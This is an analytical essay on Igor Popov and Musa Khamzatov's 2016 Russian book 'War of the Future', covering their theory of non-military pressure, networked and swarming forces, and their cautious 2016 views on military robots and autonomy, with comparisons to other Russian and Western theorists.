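# Igor Popov's theory of future war, artificial intelligence and military robots

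## Igor Popov, Musa Khamzatov and their 2016 book

Igor Mikhailovich Popov is a retired Russian colonel and military historian who writes about how wars in the coming decades will start and how armies will fight them. He and Musa Khamzatov, another retired colonel, wrote *Voina budushchego* (*War of the Future*), an 832-page book published in Moscow in 2016. They argue that financial, informational, psychological and political pressure can bring down a state while its army remains intact, and they ask what kind of forces, including robots, a country would need in such conflicts. The book has no English edition, so readers who don't know Russian rely on the few scholars who have studied it, above all Gudrun Persson. She was head of Russian studies at the Swedish Defence Research Agency when she wrote *The War of the Future*, a review essay that the NATO Defense College published in July 2017.

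### The authors

Popov served in the Soviet and then the Russian armed forces, with postings to Ethiopia in 1977–78 and Afghanistan in 1985, and worked for 28 years in psychological operations and research. He knows Chinese, has written a book on Russia and China, and for years ran several websites on future war. Khamzatov started as a fighter pilot and later held staff and command positions, some of them in the General Staff, which plans Russia's military operations. Their joint book reflects these different backgrounds, with one strand on the psychology and ideas of war and another on present and future operations. Persson could at times tell fairly easily which man had written most of an essay. Popov must have written the passage that criticizes the official Russian translation of Sun Tzu and refers readers to the Chinese original (p. 38).

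Before their 2016 book, Popov and Khamzatov co-wrote *Nekotorye aspekty analiza voenno-politicheskoi obstanovki* ("Some Aspects of the Analysis of the Military-Political Situation") with ten others (Aleksandrov, Borishpolets and colleagues, 2014). The 874-page work came from MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university.

Igor Popov can be confused with other Popovs in this literature, none of whom contributed to *War of the Future*. Pavel Popov was a deputy defence minister, and Colonel Sergei Popov headed the ministry's robotics centre. An "S. Popov", possibly the same Sergei, wrote about robots for the army journal *Armeyskiy Sbornik* in 2017.

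### What kind of book it is

Popov and Khamzatov fairly describe their book as neither an academic textbook nor a traditional work of military theory. Its twenty essays cover subjects as varied as cyber war, military robotics, the meaning of "victory" and "enemy", and the place of gender in asymmetric conflicts. It has far more illustrations than is usual in Russian military theory, and several chapters reprint long extracts from older and foreign writers whom Popov and Khamzatov want people to read. Persson found few definitive answers in the book but many perspectives on each question, which she considered a merit.

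An appendix of almost 170 pages reproduces round tables that Popov and Khamzatov organised at the Moscow newspaper *Nezavisimoe voennoe obozrenie* (Independent Military Review). One, in April 2013, dealt with the war in Syria. Its participants included Yurii Baluevskii, a former chief of the General Staff, and Igor Strelkov (also known as Girkin), who commanded separatist fighters in eastern Ukraine a year later. Another, in February 2015, dealt with "hybrid war", the Western label for mixing military and non-military methods. In *Russian Military Theorists Consider Future War* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2016), Roger McDermott, an analyst of the Russian military, described the book as the product of three years of such discussion. He listed cyberspace and military robotics among the other topics, and thought the book was aimed at career General Staff officers but written in a style that could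 reach well beyond them. He also noted that Popov and Khamzatov admitted they could not solve the problem of prediction and instead offered some thoughts on how warfare might develop.

### A closed profession

Popov and Khamzatov wrote much of the book out of irritation with military organisations, which they think are conservative everywhere (pp. 13–14, 635–636). They think Russia's is particularly unwilling to learn from anyone outside the system (pp. 102–106). Their main example of an outsider worth learning from is Ivan Blokh (1836–1901), a financier whose six-volume *Budushchaia voina* came out in 1898. They write that Blokh understood the essence of war profoundly even though he had no military education (p. 633).

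Popov and Khamzatov contrast Russia with the United States, where, by their account, sergeants as well as generals and admirals discuss strategy (p. 96), as do political scientists, biologists, psychologists, journalists, programmers, historians and economists (pp. 96–97). They believe this openness has put American military thought far ahead of Russian. They also say bureaucrats have made Russian conferences dreary and empty, and profess surprise that Westerners do not regard attending a conference as a punishment (p. 106).

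They also cite Aleksandr Svechin (1878–1938), the Soviet strategist they call "the Russian Clausewitz" (p. 77), in support of the argument. He warned that without broad discussion, strategy would become the property of a caste cut off from everybody else. A separate essay on military elites (pp. 41–67) extends the complaint to officer training. They think the quality of these elites has declined across the post-Soviet states despite twenty years of reform. They blame this partly on globalisation, demography and technical change, and partly on a habit of treating war as a manufacturing process, a matter of engineering and know-how, when it is a social and political event that demands unusual people.

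Popov and Khamzatov's criticism of Russian military science is less of a dissent than its tone suggests. *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* (McDermott, 2021) recounts that two naval officers complained in the General Staff's own journal in 2005 that Russian military science had largely lost its power to predict. In 2013 the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told military scientists that their field could not compare with its height before the Second World War. The establishment had not shut civilians out altogether either, since one purpose of Moscow's Academy of Military Sciences was to bring them into the discussion. Popov and Khamzatov differed in their remedy. Official speakers mostly asked the existing institutions to do better, whereas the two colonels wanted sergeants and biologists to take part.

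The Norwegian scholar Tor Bukkvoll, whose 2011 study McDermott quotes, found that a clear majority of Russian military theorists never refer to foreign work, probably because they don't know English, and that much of their debate is in-house as a result, which risks groupthink. Popov and Khamzatov do use foreign work, quoting current American joint doctrine at length to show that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz still influences it. They count at least 27 definitions of war in Clausewitz and have little patience with people who know only the one that calls war the continuation of politics by other means.

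### The quarrel over future war

Persson describes two main schools in Russian strategic thought. One puts its trust in modern technology. The other, the traditionalists, stresses the qualities of the soldier and claims Clausewitz and Svechin as its own. Her sources for this account include a text by Popov.

Major General Vladimir Slipchenko (1935–2005) was the central figure on the technological side. He divided the history of war into generations according to the weapons used. McDermott reproduces the scheme from a 2004 book by Slipchenko.

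| Generation | Period | How wars are fought | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 BC–AD 900 | Hand to hand, with primitive arms | Destroy the enemy and take his weapons |
| Second | 900–1700 | Firearms, some distance between the sides, sea battles near the coast | Destroy the enemy and subdue his territory |
| Third | 1700–1800 | More firepower and precision, trenches, battles on the oceans | Destroy the enemy, his economy and his political system |
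| Fourth | 1800–1945 | Automatic weapons, tanks, air battles | Destroy the enemy's forces, economy and political system |
| Fifth | 1945–1990 | Nuclear weapons and the balance of terror | Political goals, which nuclear weapons cannot achieve |
| Sixth | From 1990 | Precision weapons and defences against them, information and electronic warfare | Destroy the enemy's economy from a distance |

The last row is Slipchenko's forecast of sixth-generation war between modern states. One side would fire long-range precision weapons, mostly at civilian targets, until the other's economy collapsed. He called this "non-contact" war because the two armies would not meet. He expected wars to become shorter and nuclear weapons to slowly lose importance, because a government is more likely to use a conventional missile than a nuclear one. Two new bodies, one for strategic attack and one for strategic defence,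 would replace armies, navies and air forces, and troops on the ground would chiefly support the air force. He also sketched a seventh generation, which he expected around the 2050s, when information would become a weapon in its own right rather than a support to combat.

Army General Makhmut Gareev (1923–2019), the long-serving president of the Academy of Military Sciences, fought in the Second World War, and it shaped his thinking for the rest of his life. In a 2005 article that Persson cites, he attacked the theory of sixth-generation warfare, along with fashionable labels such as asymmetrical, distance and system-network war. He argued that the study of future war had to rest on historical experience. He still published a book with Slipchenko that same year, *Budushchaia voina* (Future War).

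Gareev also had an opponent of his own generation in Stepan Tiushkevich, another veteran and a professor of military history. Tiushkevich spoke of a "crisis of military thought" and wanted the foundations of the war sciences to be an independent discipline. In an exchange that ran through the summer of 2013, Gareev replied that nobody needed such a "mega theory" and that the field consisted only of the theory of the art of war, including military history. Both agreed that the scientific level of the profession had to rise.

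Popov and Khamzatov drew on both sides of this dispute. Persson groups them with the traditionalists for their views on Svechin and Clausewitz, and with the technologists for their chapters on robotics, sixth-generation wars and system-network war, their variant of the American idea of linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Gareev had mocked the term "system-network war" eleven years earlier, but a traditionalist could agree with their objection to war as "engineering". McDermott's 2016 article reports that they also combine both positions on the Great Patriotic War, the Russian name for the war against Germany in 1941–45. They hold that its experience will stay relevant for Russian officers, but that future wars call for fundamentally different approaches and new technology.

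Persson concedes that two schools are an oversimplification and that they often overlap. Bukkvoll makes a finer division, based on how each group deals with limited budgets. His traditionalists ignore budgets and want both mass and high technology, his "modernists" would trade manpower for technology, and his "revolutionaries" would give technology full priority. By that test the two colonels look rather more traditional than their vocabulary suggests, because they have not decided what to give up. According to Wawrzeniuk and Göransson (2021), in *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications*, the colonels want the state to keep forces for "all kinds of conflicts", from proxy war up to a global one (pp. 588–589).

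Their next joint project was more historical. *Voina budushchego: vzgliad iz proshlogo* ("War of the Future: A View from the Past"), which they published in Moscow in 2020, is a two-volume digest of the Russian Imperial Army's ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The first volume is 848 pages long.

### Reception and influence

Western specialists received *War of the Future* warmly. Persson called it an important book, partly because she saw its essays as a corrective to the way many Western commentators after 2014 had built a "Gerasimov doctrine" out of one translated article. The essays show a real debate with a long history. Jeffrey Larsen (2017), in his preface to *The War of the Future*, described Popov and Khamzatov as prominent commentators and their book as important and new. McDermott liked that they had not got bogged down in definitions, as often happens in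 this field.

The criticisms concern what the book leaves out. Popov and Khamzatov insist that Russia should base its military doctrine on national interests, a term they say the West understands clearly, and not on a list of dangers and threats, as it does now (p. 17). They never say what Russia's interests are, which Persson found odd given how hard they press the point. She also found little on strategic deterrence and no mention of Andrei Kokoshin, who had argued for years that Russia leaned too heavily on nuclear weapons and needed precision weapons to deter with. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson cite a passage in which Popov and Khamzatov rely on Russia's nuclear and conventional deterrent to make a large-scale invasion unlikely (p. 110), so their forecast depends a good deal on deterrence even though they analyse it little. McDermott objected that they hardly consider a direct fight between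 two opponents who both have networked forces.

Persson also saw a political constraint, since a writer has to fit the official narrative to count in the Russian debate. She thought Popov and Khamzatov were somewhat trapped between that need and their wish to move the discussion forward. She judged that they still managed to criticise the authorities and offer bolder theory than usual. On several major points, though, they repeat what the military leadership was already saying, so when a general voices an idea that is also in their book, it is hard to tell whether the book influenced him.

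McDermott's 2016 article comes closest to claiming that the book had influence. He took the book as evidence that Russia's military leaders had a practical interest in such questions, not just an academic one, and warned Western governments against dismissing these discussions as obscure. Baluevskii's presence at the newspaper round table on Syria fits that reading, although he was by then a former chief of the General Staff. But interest in these questions doesn't show that military leaders adopted Popov and Khamzatov's ideas. When McDermott asked Russian contacts for his 2021 paper whose ideas mattered, they put researchers at the General Staff's own Center for Military-Strategic Research near the top, among them Sergei Chekinov and Sergei Bogdanov.

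Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, both of the Swedish Defence University, are more careful. They surveyed Russian writing on future war from 2014 to 2019 and chose four publications for their prominence: two flagship journals of the defence ministry, the journal of a research institute attached to the presidential administration, and *War of the Future*, the only book. They say the book holds an important position in Russian military discussions but make no claim about its effect on policy. They see no necessary link between visions of future war and military decisions, which also depend on competing political interests, inherited equipment and habits, and the arms industry.

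Foreign studies have sometimes cited Popov and Khamzatov's work without naming them. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army Futures and Concepts Center, opens its survey of Russian definitions of a robot with one from the round table on combat robots that *Nezavisimoe voennoe obozrenie* published in March 2016. The footnote credits an "Independent Expert Analysis Center" and gives no author.

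## Non-military pressure and networked forces in their account of war

Popov and Khamzatov start from Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of violence to compel an opponent to do our will. They think Russian theorists have neglected this definition, since most dwell on the link between war and politics (p. 182). The two colonels argue that because Clausewitz did not specify military violence, the word must now also cover economic, political, religious, ideological, psychological and cultural violence, whose purpose is not always to kill (p. 185). The rest of their model, as Persson sets it out, follows from this reading, which implies that a state attacked through banks and broadcasters can lose a war before its army fights.

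Popov had made part of this argument on his own in 2014, in a long chapter for the MGIMO volume. There he called the "act of violence" formula more important than the famous one about politics, and closer to how Western militaries now understand war. As evidence he quoted Pentagon documents from 2009 to 2013 that describe war as a contest of hostile wills. He also quoted Grant Hammond of the US Air Force's war college, who warned in 1994 that a future war between industrial states might be practically invisible.

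Clausewitz supports their wide definition of violence less than they claim. In the opening chapter of *On War* he specifies that he means physical force, which he treats as the means of war, with the imposition of will as the end. The American documents also keep the word "violent". The wider definition is a problem in practice too, because governments put economic and ideological pressure on each other all the time, and if that is violence, it is hard to say when a country is at peace. A government that accepts the definition can also present its own attack as a reply to one already under way.

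### How a state falls

In the scenario Popov and Khamzatov describe, a conflict inside a state grows into what they call a "gravitational field" that pulls in outsiders (p. 29). Foreign armies may intervene openly, alone or as a coalition. The invasion may also be covert, carried out by extremist organisations, criminal groups, intelligence officers and special forces instead of regular army divisions. Information warfare makes it hard to tell who is fighting whom and which reports are true.

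Russian writers use the term "controlled chaos" for disorder that outside powers deliberately create inside a state to weaken or break it. Popov and Khamzatov regard demonstrations that push whole countries into this condition as a new type of warfare, in which foreign troops only sometimes appear (p. 212). Their list of participants includes rebels, criminal gangs, terrorist networks, mercenaries, special forces, peacekeepers, aid organisations, journalists and civil-society volunteers (pp. 212–213). A government that groups aid workers and activists with mercenaries will find it difficult to recognise when a protest is not part of a war.

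In such a war, the attacker aims more to control the opponent, including by paralysing him physically and psychologically, than to take ground or destroy troops. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson report that Popov and Khamzatov add three fields of operation to land, sea and air: cyberspace, the cognitive sphere, and the "anthroposphere", roughly the world of human society and culture. Popov and Khamzatov expect new weapons for these fields, including informational, cyber and "psychopharmaceutical" ones (p. 415). They believe "contemporary social technologies" can neutralise even the most sophisticated conventional arms (pp. 594–595). In their view, rulers tend to underestimate these methods because they are invisible, yet they may do more damage than bombs, so ordinary weapons could prove more humane in the long run (pp. 595–599).

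They give the Soviet Union, Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Ukraine in 2014 as examples of states whose armed forces failed to save them. They return to the Soviet case more than once because the country had a huge army and nuclear weapons, and neither saved it (pp. 29–30, 596). They place its collapse in the context of "colour revolutions", mass protests that bring down a government, as in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004.

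Popov and Khamzatov claim, as the Russian leadership does, that the West directed these events, but this is disputed. Historians usually explain the Soviet collapse by economic failure, nationalism in the republics and a struggle for power in Moscow. The American president, George H. W. Bush, even warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" when he visited Kyiv in August 1991. In 2014, Ukraine's President Yanukovych fled after months of domestic protest, and Russian soldiers then seized Crimea. Western governments had funded civic groups in Ukraine and openly sympathised with the protesters, so the claim that they were involved has some basis, but their involvement fell far short of control.

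Iraq and Libya are poor examples for a different reason. A large American-led army invaded Iraq, and in Libya armed rebels won with the help of NATO aircraft. Both cases show a weak army losing to a strong one, which would surprise no traditional theorist. Only the Soviet Union fits the strong version of the thesis, in which a state disappears while its powerful military is still intact.

By 2016 these were not fringe views in Moscow. Vladimir Putin used the term "controlled chaos" in an article on defence in 2012, and Russia's National Security Strategy of December 2015 named colour revolutions as a threat to the state for the first time. Aleksandr Bartosh, a prolific writer on hybrid war, claimed that controlled chaos was an American "technology" that had destroyed the Soviet Union. In a 2017 lecture to senior officers, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov accused the United States of deliberately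 creating chaos in Iraq, Syria and Libya, but thought it had done so unintentionally in Afghanistan. Persson suggests reading the discussion partly as a reaction to the social upheaval that followed the Soviet collapse.

### Striking the sponsor, defending the rear

Popov and Khamzatov distinguish the immediate opponent from the sponsor behind him in "new-type wars", their term for wars that mix non-military means with irregular fighters and small regular forces. They think a preventive blow against the sponsor is better than using all one's strength on the opponent. The blow should begin with financial, economic, cyber, informational or cultural measures, with physical force used later, if at all (pp. 594–595). This fits their view that Russia's military doctrine may be defensive in form but should be offensive in content, which they insist is different from being aggressive (p. 18). Gerasimov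 similarly told journalists in September 2016, after the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, that a defensive operation now includes preventive offensive action in some directions.

The weak point of Popov and Khamzatov's remedy is that it requires a government to identify the sponsor early enough to strike first, although they themselves say that information warfare hides who is fighting whom. If the government is wrong, or if there is no sponsor, it has started the conflict it meant to prevent. They also quote Svechin's advice to plan according to the adversary's logic and not one's own (p. 155). A planner who followed that advice would have to ask how a preventive cyber or financial attack would look to the adversary, especially when the supposed sponsor has nuclear weapons.

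They hold that the strategic rear no longer exists. An enemy can act directly against the economy, the population, infrastructure and the services that keep people alive, and neither the Interior Troops nor a National Guard can resist that on its own. They conclude that every state institution, armed or civilian, has to take part in territorial defence (p. 562). The official Military Doctrine of 2014 contained similar ideas. It listed information operations aimed at young people's patriotic traditions among the domestic military dangers and called for preparing the economy for mobilisation.

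### What they took from the United States

The disappearance of the rear is also an American idea. Its source is a 1989 article in the *Marine Corps Gazette* by William Lind and four officers, which Popov summarised in a 2014 chapter. They introduced the term "fourth-generation war" and expected the whole of the enemy's society to become the battlefield, leaving no strategic rear. Small groups would fight with little supply, massed troops would mainly be a good target, and the aim would be to make the enemy collapse from within. They thought television news might become a more powerful weapon than armoured divisions. Much of this reappears in *War of the Future*, but the two colonels cast the United States as the attacker, whereas the Americans worried about terrorists and guerrillas attacking it.

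"The Blitzkrieg of the 21st Century" (pp. 510–536), Popov and Khamzatov's closest study of an American campaign, examines the 2003 invasion of Iraq in detail and asks whether it was the last conventional war or the first of a new kind. They leave the question open. They are most interested in the aftermath, the chaos and the creation of ISIS, the jihadist group that later seized much of Iraq and Syria. From this they infer that the world may be entering an age of long, slow conflicts fought in the interests of a few geopolitical forces and global elites, with the capture of territory and wealth as a by-product (p. 536). The evidence supports the claim about long conflicts better than the claim about whose interests they serve. Iraq did sink into years of violence, but the violence harmed the United States so much that it is hard to see it as a plan that worked.

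In 2014 Popov had given a more ordinary military explanation for the Iraqi army's defeat. He said it lost because it fought strength against strength, on terms that suited the Americans, and that the coalition ran into serious difficulty only afterwards, when irregular fighters refused to fight that way. He quoted a retired American officer, Greg Wilcox, who noted that tank crews and artillerymen in Iraq often had to fight on foot without being trained for it.

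Popov found a general version of this point in the work of Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a Harvard political scientist who studied wars between strong and weak sides over two centuries. Arreguín-Toft distinguished direct strategies, which target the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones such as guerrilla war, which target the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides chose the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they chose different kinds. He concluded that the United States needed ordinary troops for wars against similar armies and specially trained ones for wars against guerrillas. Two years later Popov and Khamzatov recommended much the same division of forces for Russia.

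### From networks to knowledge

Russia had been trying to build its own version of American network-centric warfare since 2008, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*, which finds the approach's origins in the "Revolution in Military Affairs". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, had championed that idea, so the approach Russia was adapting was partly Soviet in origin.

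In their own variant, system-network war, Popov and Khamzatov expect networked weapons to shorten the time between a commander seeing a target and acting on it, and to increase each platform's firepower and manoeuvrability. Weapons, reconnaissance, command, navigation, supply and maintenance would form one "system of systems", linked through cyberspace. In Eurasia Daily Monitor, McDermott thought this variant might fit what the Russian military was pursuing better than the American original. He added that it let Popov and Khamzatov connect networks to territorial defence, which American writers had less reason to do.

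The next step is "knowledge-centric" war, in which the network carries knowledge instead of information. Roughly, this means understanding what an enemy unit is about to do instead of just seeing it as a dot on a screen. Individual soldiers would share the picture of the operation that only commanders used to have, so command could be decentralised. Other Russian writers drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Vyacheslav Zimonin, a professor of military history whom Wawrzeniuk and Göransson also discuss, expected better communications to let the top leadership run the war centrally. Popov and Khamzatov's version is harder for an army to adopt, because sharing the commander's knowledge with soldiers achieves little unless he also trusts them to act on it.

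For networked forces, they adopted "swarming" tactics from John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the American research organisation RAND (pp. 584–586). Arquilla and Ronfeldt divided the history of fighting into four forms. In the melee, each man fights for himself. Massing introduced formations and discipline, and in manoeuvre, forces look for a weak point to hit with superior force. In a swarm, many small, connected units strike the same target from all directions at once, disperse, and come together to strike again. Strategy is set centrally, each unit chooses its own tactics, and there is no front line. The main purpose is to break the enemy's cohesion so that his troops can no longer manoeuvre or fire effectively.

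As Popov explained in 2014, Arquilla and Ronfeldt found earlier examples of swarming among nomads and Mongols, in the German submarine packs that hunted Atlantic convoys, and in the British fighters that met German bombers in the Second World War. They thought the information a swarm needs had changed. Units must constantly know where the target and the other units are, so the method depends on communications surviving the fight.

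### The units they want

Popov and Khamzatov would build the force for new-type wars around elite troops: airborne forces, special forces, rangers and marines, together with semi-regular units (pp. 589–591). They want small, mobile formations that behave unpredictably and deal "pinpricks", because they fear that the overwhelming firepower of traditional forces may be ineffective against irregular fighters. A typical unit would have a company of combat troops alongside teams for information warfare, psychological operations and cyber operations. In line with their complaint about a closed profession, it would also mix officers with civilian historians, economists, physicists, anthropologists, psychologists and specialists in culture, and would need to include a number of women (pp. 589–593).

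In their most unusual proposal, Popov and Khamzatov want to replace the infantry fighting vehicle, the tracked armoured carrier that Russian motorised infantry ride in, with a standard "infantry helicopter" in cities. The helicopter would be highly automated and carry two crew, two gunners and six soldiers, about as many people as the vehicle it replaces. Light transport platforms and other automated systems would support it (pp. 592–594).

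They address a real problem, because armoured vehicles are easy to trap in narrow streets. A force that can land on a roof avoids the streets, but a helicopter hovering between buildings is an easy target. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militiamen shot down two American Black Hawks with rocket-propelled grenades, and the attempt to reach the crews turned a short raid into an all-night battle. Replacing armoured vehicles with one aircraft for every six infantrymen would also be extremely expensive.

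### Gerasimov, Chekinov and Bogdanov, and Messner

Gerasimov's February 2013 article starts from the same point as *War of the Future*. He suggested that the Arab Spring might be typical of wars in this century, wrote that the line between war and peace was blurring, and put the ratio of non-military to military measures at four to one. Yet he remained interested in heavy weapons. According to Riddle's *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*, high-end conventional capabilities shaped Russian thinking just as much in these years, especially the mass use of precision weapons against a country's critical infrastructure.

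Gerasimov, like Popov and Khamzatov, wrote of a twenty-first-century blitzkrieg, but he meant something different by it. In a 2016 article on the lessons of Syria, he used the phrase for the American plan for Prompt Global Strike, the ability to hit targets anywhere on earth within hours. He worried that such weapons could threaten Russia's nuclear deterrent even with conventional warheads. Popov and Khamzatov connected the phrase with Iraq and slow disintegration. In the same article, Gerasimov described political, economic and informational measures as working with the support of military force, whereas Popov and Khamzatov think such measures can sometimes bring down a state without it.

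Chekinov and Bogdanov, the General Staff researchers, published their article on "new-generation war" in *Military Thought* in 2013. Like Popov and Khamzatov, they put information and psychological pressure first and learned mainly from American campaigns. But they describe a war that follows a set sequence. Propaganda, deception, and economic and diplomatic pressure prepare for electronic attack and massed air and missile strikes, and ground troops enter last to deal with any remaining resistance. This is much closer to Slipchenko's war of precision strikes than to anything in Popov and Khamzatov, who describe conflicts that may never reach a decisive battle and may not clearly end. The labels do not reliably distinguish the two theories, since Chekinov and Bogdanov themselves later wrote of "new-type war", and Riddle notes that the Russian military adopted the term too.

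The oldest of these sources is Evgenii Messner (1891–1974), a tsarist officer who fought for the Whites in the civil war and spent the rest of his life in exile. His theory of "rebellion war" (*miatezhevoina*) described a worldwide conflict fought through terrorism, illegal armed groups and psychological warfare. During the Cold War, he argued that nuclear weapons deterred the great powers so well that they had moved their struggle into other fields. Popov and Khamzatov quote him often and equate his rebellion wars with asymmetric wars (p. 325), which they define by the kind of participants, not their relative strength (p. 322). A war between two armies is symmetric by this definition, however unequal they are.

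Popov and Khamzatov disagree with Messner's later followers about technology and territory. Sergei Anchukov, a former colonel at the General Staff's Centre for Strategic Studies, argued around 2000 that technical superiority mattered little in such wars and could even become a weakness. He also thought the winner had to control territory or face partisans. Popov and Khamzatov have much more confidence in networks and new weapons, and they consider control of people more important than control of land. Iraq after 2003, their favourite case, tends to support Anchukov on both points.

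### The large war

Popov and Khamzatov want Russia to keep the rest of its army alongside elite units. They also want it to keep its strategic nuclear weapons and separate service branches so that it is ready for every kind of conflict (pp. 588–589). In new-type wars, most of the regular forces would mainly make shows of strength to stop a conflict from turning into open fighting. Popov and Khamzatov want the force structure to be flexible, modular and versatile, principles that McDermott considered sound but hardly new.

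They say Russia can already withstand three kinds of opponent: high-technology forces from advanced economies, traditional twentieth-century-style armies, and irregular groups. McDermott faulted their account for neglecting opponents with networks of their own, which high-technology forces would have. He noticed that it distinguishes between owning networked equipment and conducting networked operations, but it says little about the operations beyond acknowledging that future wars will use high technology among populations whose loyalties matter.

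The omission is serious because an equal opponent would attack the network first, and both swarming and shared knowledge fail without it. Pavel Dulnev and Vladimir Orlyanskiy of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences had already made this point in a 2015 article, which Wawrzeniuk and Göransson include in their survey. They named automated command systems and precision weapons as the top targets in a future war. They expected shorter operations and heavier losses, and thought that one side's entire operational structure might be disabled.

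## Robots and artificial intelligence in their forecasts

Popov and Khamzatov want networked forces and expect new kinds of weapons, but they do not expect robots to take over the fighting soon. They set out their views in most detail at a round table that *Nezavisimoe voennoe obozrenie* held in February 2016 and published on 4 March as *Boevye roboty v budushchikh voinakh* ("Combat Robots in Future Wars"). Military Review's English translation is titled *Fighting robots in future wars*. Popov was scientific director of Epokha, the analysis centre that organised the round table. According to the newspaper's subtitle, which Thomas translates, Russian experts were predicting an explosive increase in battlefield robots, but Popov's own contribution was much more cautious.

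### What counts as a robot

Popov began by warning that countries were already racing to develop robots, and that falling behind now could be disastrous because an army that joined late would face opponents with an undeniable technological advantage. He thought Russia was fairly well placed, with a scientific base, talented people and support from its leaders. But he wanted a serious discussion without propaganda, and he went on to argue mostly for caution.

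He complained that people used "robot" for radio-controlled toys, car gearboxes, factory arms, surgical instruments and "smart" bombs and missiles, as well as for drones and humanoid machines. He wanted experts to agree on separate terms for remotely controlled, automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, so that officials would not expect more from a machine than it could do. He suggested keeping "robot" for systems that have artificial intelligence and are highly or fully independent of people. By that standard, only a handful of robots existed in 2016, and everything else was at best an automated or remotely controlled device.

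Popov did not specify how much independence counts as "high". Dmitry Kolesnikov, who ran the autonomous vehicle service at the truck maker KAMAZ's innovation centre, had a clearer test. He called a vehicle a robot only at stages four and five of the car industry's scale of automation. At stage four, the vehicle tells the driver what it is about to do and goes ahead if the driver does not respond. At stage five, the driver cannot intervene.

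The defence ministry used the word "robot" much more loosely than Popov, who did not count vehicles that a soldier steers by radio. The ministry's online military dictionary defined a combat robot as a device with humanlike behaviour that wholly or partly performs human functions in combat, and it counted remotely controlled machines as the first generation.

This mattered because the ministry had a target to meet. A 2014 programme set the goal of robotising 30 per cent of Russia's combat power by 2025, according to *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The ministry could make progress towards this goal under the dictionary's definition by buying remotely controlled vehicles, but under Popov's it would have needed machines that hardly existed anywhere. The unmanned vehicles that Russia used were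 still remotely operated in early 2022.

### The cost rule

Popov was confident that engineers could build a humanoid combat robot. He doubted that an army would want one, because of the time and money it would take to produce hundreds or thousands. He cited a general rule that a weapon must not cost more than its target, and thought no commander of a future robot brigade would risk his androids in a frontal attack on fortified positions. He found it hard to imagine an android doing better than a professional soldier on any battlefield except radioactive ground.

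The prices in this table are illustrative and based on the assumption that the humanoid robot destroys its target in every attack, whether or not the robot survives.

| Weapon | Price | Target and its value | Weapons used up per target | Cost per target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, lost in every attack | $1,000,000 | Machine-gun post, $50,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | Fails |
| Humanoid robot, surviving 95% of attacks | $1,000,000 | Machine-gun post, $50,000 | 1 in 20 | $50,000 | Breaks even |
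| Small armed drone, hitting once in 20 attempts | $1,000 | Truck, $100,000 | 20 | $20,000 | Passes |

The calculation multiplies the weapon's price by the number the army uses up for each target destroyed. By this rule, an expensive robot is worth using only if it almost always comes back, while a cheap one can be worth using even if it misses nineteen times out of twenty. Popov applied the rule only against androids, but it also strongly supports using cheap, expendable machines, such as the drones both sides have used in Ukraine since 2022.

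The rule judges a target by its price, which is a poor guide to its importance, since one machine-gun post can hold up a whole battalion. It also ignores the soldiers whom a robot would replace. If three soldiers would die taking the same post without a robot, and the army puts the cost of training, compensation and replacement at $200,000 each, it could justify spending $650,000 on the attack instead of $50,000. An army that puts a high value on its soldiers' lives will therefore want robots sooner than the rule implies. The ministry's main argument for robots was that they would reduce casualties, which Colonel Sergei Popov, the head of its robotics centre, called the most important benefit in an interview that same month.

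He thought tactical commanders needed more modest equipment, namely remotely controlled or automated air and ground systems for reconnaissance, observation and tracking, along with engineering vehicles. He expected demand for civilian and dual-use robots to exceed military demand in the near future. A robotic arm for a car factory is much easier to build than even the most primitive remotely controlled army transporter, because nobody is trying to destroy the arm. Kolesnikov's plans for driverless trucks fitted this forecast. The law kept highly automated vehicles off public roads, so he expected them to start in warehouses, large factories and other closed sites.

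Popov nevertheless wanted Russia's defence industry to lead the development of robots, because it had the resources and skills. He also insisted that every part of a military robot, from the bolts to the chips, be made in Russia. That would prevent foreign suppliers from cutting off the army, but it makes his cost rule harder to satisfy, since parts made in small domestic runs usually cost more than those bought on the world market. Russia was also some way from meeting the condition. Kolesnikov said its electronics industry still had to develop a common range of sensors, computers and control units for autonomous vehicles. Popov thought a real breakthrough would need advances in materials, nanotechnology and brain research, and he understood why experts were sceptical when officials boasted of Russian robots without equal in the world.

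### Khamzatov's comparison with early aircraft

Khamzatov, who had coordinated scientific and technical development for the commander-in-chief of the Ground Forces in 2010–11, was more expansive. He compared robots in 2016 with aircraft before the First World War. Enthusiasts had developed those aircraft by trial and error, and most designers could not imagine that factories would be making tens of thousands of them after a couple of years of war. He expected robots to follow the same course, with slow private research and then explosive growth once a war created the demand and governments made them a priority. He suspected that many senior leaders had only a vague idea of which robots the army needed, or why.

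The comparison with the aircraft of the First World War supports a forecast about the number of robots better than one about their autonomy, because aircraft multiplied enormously but all had pilots. War also does not bring every promising machine into wide use. Other speakers mentioned the Soviet "teletanks" of the 1930s, which crews steered by radio. These never became a standard weapon, even though the largest tank war in history followed within a few years.

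Khamzatov thought an "era of robotic armies" had already begun, because ordinary weapons were becoming more intelligent while computing power was getting cheaper. As a result, designers produced better robots so quickly that each generation was obsolete before factories could start mass production. Khamzatov did not say how to avoid this, though buying in small batches and building upgradeable machines would help.

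Khamzatov, like Popov, saw a large gap between ambition and existing machines, especially on the ground. A drone moves through air, which is much the same in every direction, but a ground robot has to cross ditches, rivers and man-made obstacles while avoiding mines and enemy fire, and the situation may change every second. As a result, most ground combat robots were really remotely controlled vehicles, useful only in limited conditions. He warned that preparing, transporting and maintaining them could cost much more than their results were worth.

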